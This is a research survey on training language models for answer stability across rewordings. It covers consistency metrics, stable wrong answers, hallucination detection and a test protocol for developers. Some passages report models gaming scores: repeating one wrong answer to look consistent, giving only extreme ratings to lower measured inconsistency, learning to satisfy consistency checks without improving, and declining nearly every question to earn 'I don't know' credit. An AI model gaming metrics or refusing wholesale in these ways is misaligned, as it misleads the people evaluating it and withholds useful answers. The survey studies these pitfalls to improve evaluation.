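Two experiments went in the opposite direction and made wrong answers disagree more. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) trained models on several phrasings of each correct answer. They also used preference training that favoured varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The phrasings all had the same meaning, but after training the models' wrong answers differed more in meaning too. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the results were:

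| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 58.8% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.803 | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on varied phrasings | 0.805 | 51.8% |
| Preference for varied answers | 0.807 | 58.8% |
| Both kinds of training for variety | 0.839 | 52.8% |

The highest AUROC is hard to interpret because accuracy fell by six points. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the AUROC while making the model much less accurate, perhaps because it added errors that were easy to spot. The clearest evidence comes from preference training, which improved detection without reducing accuracy. The approach only works if the model has some doubt for the training to bring out.

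Yu and colleagues used an answer key to reward agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. Let $Q$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $a$ be the share of the other samples that agree with it. The reward is

$$Q+\lambda\,[\,Q a+(1-Q)(1-a)\,]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Suppose eight samples contain three Canberras, four Sydneys and one Melbourne. With $\lambda=1$, each Canberra earns 1 + 2/7 = 1.29, each Sydney earns 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, and Melbourne earns 1.00. The wrong answer that most samples share therefore earns the least.

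This raised Llama's average AUROC from 0.747 to 0.834 and lowered its ECE from 0.173 to 0.108. Accuracy on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, rose from 18.8% to 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for the right-or-wrong reward. One possible reason for the difference is that the formula can reward a wrong answer more than a right one when $\lambda$ is high. In the example, the lone Melbourne would get a higher reward than a correct Canberra if $\lambda$ exceeded 1.4. Yu and colleagues start with a low $\lambda$ and raise it during training, so that correctness counts for more while right answers are still rare.

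### Could the doubt survive somewhere else?

Supporters of stability training can reply that even if a model's answers never vary, its uncertainty could remain in its stated probabilities, like those Damani and colleagues trained models to give, or in its word probabilities or internal activity.

Some evidence for this comes from models without stability training. On Tan and colleagues' stable errors, classifiers that read internal activity did far better than semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA questions where all ten samples agreed, Liu found that the average uncertainty over individual words had an AUROC of 0.603, which is weak but better than the 0.5 from sampling. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on internal activity were better at detecting errors that persisted through every rewording than errors that some rewording fixed.

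A model can also reveal doubt when its prompt allows it to. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the share of errors where the model stayed wrong and confident under every variation fell from 36% to 4%. For most of the other errors, the model now expressed uncertainty in at least one response. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining 4% on average.

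Huang and colleagues are less optimistic because, in Mistral 7B, they found that confident errors and confident right answers developed in much the same way from layer to layer, with no early sign of which would be wrong. The right answer was the model's top choice for the first word in under 4% of the confident errors. But a model can carry signs that an answer is doubtful without containing the right one, and a trained classifier may detect patterns that these layer-by-layer measures don't capture.

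None of these studies shows whether the signals survive stability training. A developer could avoid relying on them by keeping the version of the model from before the training, showing users the stable model's answer, and sampling the older version to check for disagreement. In the 100-question example, this would restore the 83% accuracy, because training changed none of the most common answers. Li and colleagues found that the entropy of their fine-tuned models also predicted errors in the original models, which provides some support for using one version to check another. The check would require generating several extra answers per question, and it would become less useful as the two versions' mistakes diverged.

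## Measuring consistency without rewarding uniform falsehood

A developer has to know whether stability training created stable errors before deciding whether the model needs extra checks. Many consistency scores can't show this, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer for every wording of a question gets the highest score.

### What common scores give a model that is always wrong

The agreement rate of such a model is 100%. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a score that compares correctness instead of answers. Their *paraphrastic consistency*, $P_C$, is the chance that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, and $E$ is the average over problems, then

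$$P_C=E[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2]=1-2E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

A model that is always wrong has $\theta=0$ on every problem, so its $P_C$ is a perfect 1. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. At an average accuracy of $A$, the minimum is $1-2A(1-A)$, which is 0.68 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.98 at 99%.

Srikanth and her co-authors collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. On one set, which asks for the more likely of two explanations, two simple models had a $P_C$ of 100% but an accuracy of about 52%. That would happen if each model always chose the same option. RoBERTa was right on 81.5% of these problems but had a $P_C$ of only 86.3%.

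XParaCon, the score that Choi used in *RoParQ*, measures how much accuracy varies across three wordings of a question. Each wording appears with eight different orders of the answer options, which gives three accuracies per question. The score is

$$-\log_2(\text{average standard deviation of the three accuracies})$$

so each extra point means half as much variation. When Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on maths, its XParaCon rose from 1.92 to 2.32, which means that the average standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.20. A model that is always wrong has a standard deviation of zero and an infinite score. So does a model that always picks the first option, provided the eight orders are the same for every wording.

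*POSIX* uses probabilities instead of final answers. It takes the response $y_j$ that a model gave to wording $x_j$ and measures how much the probability of that response changes under another wording $x_i$:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of wordings and $L_j$ is the length of the response in tokens. The best score is zero. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to two wordings, with a probability of 95% under one and 50% under the other. The agreement rate is 100%, but $\psi$ is ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 if "Sydney" is a single token, so the index detects changes in confidence that the agreement rate misses. However, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 95% under every wording scores zero, and the paper acknowledges that the index ignores the correct answer.

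The simplest score that avoids this problem is the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, which is zero for a model that is always wrong. In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, this score revealed the failure of agreement-only training, where agreement was 81% but only 9% of facts were right under every wording. However, the score treats a question missed under one wording the same as a question missed under all of them. Adding wordings can also lower the score but never raise it, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings.

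Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording. They treat one correct answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is free text. This argument doesn't apply to multiple choice. With four options and five wordings, a model that guesses at random each time will get about 76% of questions right at least once.

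Some tests exclude stable errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models go wrong, and counted failures only on questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. GPT-5 answered 83% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. It then got 6% of those questions wrong when given a single paraphrase, and 15% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. Neither figure includes the 17% of questions that GPT-5 first got wrong, so a model could repeat all of its initial errors without affecting its score.

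### Two models with 60% accuracy

Suppose two models answer ten questions in four wordings each. Model S, the stable one, is always right on six questions. On each of the other four, it gives the same wrong answer to every wording. Model U, the unstable one, is always right on five questions. On each of two more, it is right for two wordings and gives two different wrong answers for the others. On each of the last three, it gives four different wrong answers. Both models are right 24 times out of 40.

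| Score | Model S | Model U | A model that always repeats one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Both right or both wrong ($P_C$) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| XParaCon, with four wordings | infinite | 3.3 | infinite |
| Right under every wording | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right under at least one wording | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Stable errors | 40% | 0% | 100% |

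Model U's agreement rate is (5 + 2 × 1/6)/10 = 0.53, because on each of the two mixed questions, only one of the six pairs of wordings gets matching answers. Its $P_C$ is much higher because two different wrong answers count as consistent. Srikanth and her co-authors designed $P_C$ for questions with two options, which have only one wrong answer.

Similar pairs exist in practice. *RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on preferences expressed in different phrasings. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that ranked whole lists of responses had almost the same accuracy, at 70.0% and 69.8%, but their consistency scores were 58.0% and 16.3%.

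Which model is better depends on how its answers are used. If each user asks once and acts on the reply, the two are equally accurate on average. Model S gives two customers the same answer to the same question, however they phrase it. It is also the better choice for a task that must succeed every time, because it answers six questions correctly every time and Model U only five.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives another argument for a model like S. Developers can debug or put guardrails around a fixed, identifiable set of tasks on which a system fails, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. This is a good argument when someone can identify the failures, but Model S gives no sign of which four answers are wrong, so someone has to check its answers against a trusted source.

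Model U is the better choice if the system can ask again. Suppose it asks each question in all four wordings and answers only when the model's responses agree. With Model U, it answers five questions and gets them all right, while with Model S it answers all ten and gets four wrong. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-c$ and no answer scores 0, Model S scores $6-4c$ and Model U scores 5. Model S scores higher only if $c < 1/4$, meaning that a wrong answer does less than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

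### Scores that separate stable truth from stable error

If an answer key is available, several other measures show the difference between the two models:

| Measure | Model S | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right / stable and wrong / unstable | 60% / 40% / 0% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| Chance that another wording repeats a right answer | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Chance that another wording repeats a wrong answer | 1.00 | 0 |
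| Brier score of separate answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score of the average over wordings | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| AUROC of disagreement as an error detector | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The three shares in the first row are the easiest to understand, but "unstable" combines the two questions that Model U gets right half the time with the three that it never gets right. A fuller report would separate them. The shares also depend on the number of wordings tested. If a model gives its most common answer under 80% of all possible wordings, that answer will look stable in 41% of tests with four wordings and 11% of tests with ten.

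Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested GPT-3.5 on paraphrases and translations and calculated consistency separately for right and wrong answers. They illustrated a consistent error with the answer Marrakesh in both English and German, where Rabat was correct. GPT-3.5 was more consistent when it was right. Repeated errors are bad for a user who wants true answers, but they were useful evidence for this study. A model can learn the right answer separately in each language, but it is less likely to learn the same mistake twice, so a repeated error suggests that the model uses shared knowledge across the two languages.

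A separate consistency rate for wrong answers can mislead when training changes which errors remain. If a model gives 20 varying wrong answers and 10 stable ones, and training corrects only the 20 varying ones, the consistency of its remaining errors rises to 100% even though it has made no new stable errors. Reports therefore need to give the number of stable errors alongside the rate.

The *average over wordings* gives each answer a probability equal to the share of wordings that produce it. With more than two possible answers, the Brier score sums the squared differences between probability and outcome for every answer. A wrong answer given with certainty then scores 2, so both models score 0.80 when each answer counts separately. Averaging Model U's answers lowers its score to 0.45, and the difference of 0.35 is its variance across wordings. Averaging Model S's answers leaves its score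 at 0.80. Reporting the averaged score and the variance together therefore shows whether combining a model's answers would reduce its error.

Jeung and colleagues follow this approach for models that score a robot's progress on a task. They compare the average score across paraphrases with the true progress, and separately report how often paraphrases lead to contradictory verdicts. The weakness of using an average is that most users see only one answer. If a robot has done half of a task and a model scores its progress as 0 under one wording and 1 under another, the average of 0.5 is correct, but anyone who asks once gets a wrong score.

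*Control questions* resemble the original question but have a different answer, so a model that gives the same answer to everything fails them. A test could pair "What is the capital of Australia?" with "What is the capital of New Zealand?" and count a model as consistent only if its answer stays the same across rewordings and changes between countries. This gives the score some discriminant validity, because a model can no longer raise it merely by ignoring its input. The X-ray model that always answered yes would have failed such a test, and the robot that stopped completing the original task when it received a different instruction passed one.

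Passing doesn't show that the answers are true, however. A model that says Sydney for Australia and Auckland for New Zealand changes its answer exactly when it should and is wrong both times. Control questions also take work to write, and a control that changes several details at once may be too easy.

Credit for "I don't know" matters because a model can become more truthful without becoming more accurate or more stable. Suppose training teaches Model S to answer "I don't know" under every wording of the four questions it got wrong. Its accuracy, agreement rate and share of questions right under every wording stay the same, but its stable errors fall from 40% to zero. Under the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a 50% confidence target, its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A model can also earn this credit by declining every question, as Llama 3.1 8B nearly did on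 SimpleQA, so a tester should count how many questions the original model got right under every wording and the trained model declines.

The last row of the table gives the AUROC for detecting errors from disagreement between wordings. Disagreement is no help in detecting Model S's errors but detects Model U's almost perfectly. Comparing this AUROC before and after training is the most direct test of how stability training affects error detection, but a fall isn't always bad. If training corrects every error that varies with wording and leaves a few that don't, the AUROC drops to 0.5 even though every change was an improvement. The number of wrong answers that pass a fixed check, such as agreement across four wordings, shows whether users are worse off.

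### When nobody knows the answer

All of these remedies except control questions need an answer key, which may not exist for forecasts of future events or for chess positions that no human can judge. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for contradictions instead. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. A forecaster that breaks this rule has made at least one mistake, although the rule doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

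One study tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, turning the board around shouldn't change the rating. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, so the program occasionally makes errors that a beginner can recognise. Letting it search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking for failures deliberately found up to nine times more than random sampling.

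In their framework, a violation proves that the forecaster made an error, but passing a check doesn't prove that its forecasts are accurate. For example, a forecaster that gives 95% to an event that won't happen and 5% to its opposite passes the negation check because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how closely such checks track accuracy. They used ten rules, each with a score based on betting. If a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, someone can bet against it and be certain to profit, and the score is the largest profit they can guarantee. For an event with probability $a$ and its negation with probability $b$, the score is

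$$-2\log\bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\bigr)$$

The measure is zero when the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation, $a$ and $b$, add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, which is the threshold for a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule by at least this much in more than half of the cases.

They then compared these scores with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were already known. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

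| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Both P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P, times Q given P, equals "both P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the paraphrase rule, which is closest to what stability training rewards, predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions. Of the four rules in the table, the conditional probability rule predicted accuracy best in both sets, perhaps partly because it is harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules, including paraphrase and negation, but fails the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

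These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on part of MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so a general knowledge test was almost as informative as the ten rules combined. Paleka and colleagues also cite Raj and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA.

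Paleka and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. They asked the model several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for two paraphrases of a question would both become about 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but accuracy and consistency on other rules did not reliably improve. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to score well without forecasting any better.

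Training can also improve one kind of consistency while worsening another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter forecaster's paraphrase violations by 33% but increased its negation violations by 46%, which a test using only paraphrases would have missed.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a method that takes account of forecasts on related questions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and also improved every kind of consistency measured. When the researchers withheld the original forecaster's written reasoning from the method, the improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on that reasoning, and not only on removing contradictions between the numbers.

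Philosophy is harder still, because the answers may never become known. Nobody knows for certain whether insects are conscious, but most people would agree that two equivalent questions about it deserve the same answer. Caspar Oesterheld tested whether this kind of consistency could indicate skill at philosophical reasoning. He compared models' ratings of 398 critiques of arguments with their ratings of lightly reworded versions.

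A model that rated every critique 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, so Oesterheld divided the differences between versions by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. He also corrected for random sampling. Two averages of noisy ratings differ a little even if wording has no effect, so he subtracted the difference expected from noise:

$$(\bar x-\bar y)^2-\frac{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

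where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average ratings of the two versions over $n$ samples each.

Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with errors in ranking the critiques after Oesterheld removed one extreme model, and 0.19 with that model included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. He also ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and sampling setting. Keeping the model the same comes closer to testing whether training for consistency would help. The correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be chance, but consistency explained only about 6% of the variation in skill. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03.

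Oesterheld points out that a model can also exploit dividing by the variance. Giving only ratings of 0 and 1 increases the variance of its ratings, which lowers its measured inconsistency without making its judgements steadier.

### Agents that fail the same way every time

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues measured success and consistency separately for 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and calculated

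$$C_{\text{out}}=\text{average of }(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Five successes and five failures both give 1, while three successes out of five give 0.04. The formula is $P_C$ on a different scale, since $(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p)$, so it treats stable failure in the same way. If the four wordings counted as four runs, Model S would score 1.00 and Model U 0.80.

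Rabanser and colleagues average this with other measures, including a Brier score for the agent's stated confidence. The Brier score helps distinguish between agents that always fail, because it is worst for one that states 100% confidence and best for one that states 0%. Neither agent completes any tasks, so the success rate still has to be reported alongside the combined score.

Their rewording test divides an agent's success rate on paraphrased instructions by its success rate on the originals, and caps the ratio at 1. If the new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten others it had failed, the ratio is still 1, even though 20 outcomes have changed. Counting the changes task by task would reveal them.

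Rabanser and colleagues' combined score improved much less than accuracy did over 24 months of model releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on one of the two benchmarks, agents became no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise such scores without fixing the underlying failures.

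Other work on agents disagrees about whether consistency can replace an answer key. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) recorded 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents that chose the same tools in the same order were more likely to succeed, so it proposes this kind of consistency as a sign of quality that doesn't require correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the same general pattern, with 82–87% accuracy on tasks where an agent behaved consistently and 41–65% where it didn't. But the pattern reversed on hard tasks, where the grader marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong. The paper counts about 70% of those 52 as real errors that the agent repeated with confidence. Consistency is therefore least useful as a substitute for an answer key on hard tasks, where people are most likely to need one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language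 Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent can be perfectly consistent by failing the same way on every task.

### A test protocol for a stability-trained model

A developer who wants to know what stability training did to a model could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the test questions before training. Include common misconceptions, obscure facts, questions with no known answer and control questions. Test some of the training questions too, because a model can improve on new questions while it locks in wrong answers on the ones it trained on.
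2. Prepare about ten wordings of each question, keep some styles of rewording out of the training, and have people check a sample for changes of meaning. People should also write some of the wordings. Srikanth and her co-authors found that RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-written ones in three of four datasets.
3. Ask one wording several times to measure how much answers vary by chance. On questions about Olympic skiers, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to an identical prompt 88.9% of the time and to a paraphrase 61.5% of the time, according to Ohmer and colleagues. Only the difference between these figures is due to the wording.
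4. Compare the trained model with the original and with a version trained on the same data without the consistency reward. Repeat the training from several random starting points.
5. Sort every question into stable and right, stable and wrong, stable "I don't know", or unstable, both before and after training. Report how many questions moved from each group to each other group.
6. Measure ECE and the Brier score for token probabilities, stated percentages and the frequency of answers among samples. Do this for single wordings and for averages over wordings.
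7. Count the wrong answers that pass a fixed disagreement check before and after training, and report the AUROC beside them.
8. Decide in advance how many new stable errors would be acceptable for the intended use.

The fifth step matters most, because the usual summary scores can all improve while stable errors multiply. Suppose a developer trains Model U to give its most common answer under every wording. On the two mixed questions, the right answer is the most common, so both become stable and right. On the three questions where all four answers differ, the model settles on one of its wrong answers. The results would be:

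| | Model U before training | Model U after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Agreement rate | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Right under every wording | 50% | 70% |
| Stable errors | 0% | 30% |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers that pass a four-wording check | 0 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

Someone who asks once is better off after this training, but a system that relies on the four-wording check gives two more right answers and three more wrong ones.

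The test also has to be large enough to detect new stable errors. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, training creates 60 stable errors and removes 40. The net increase is 20, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 40. With 100 questions and the same rates, the net increase would be 2 and the interval about −4 to 8, which is too wide to show whether stable errors had become more or less common.
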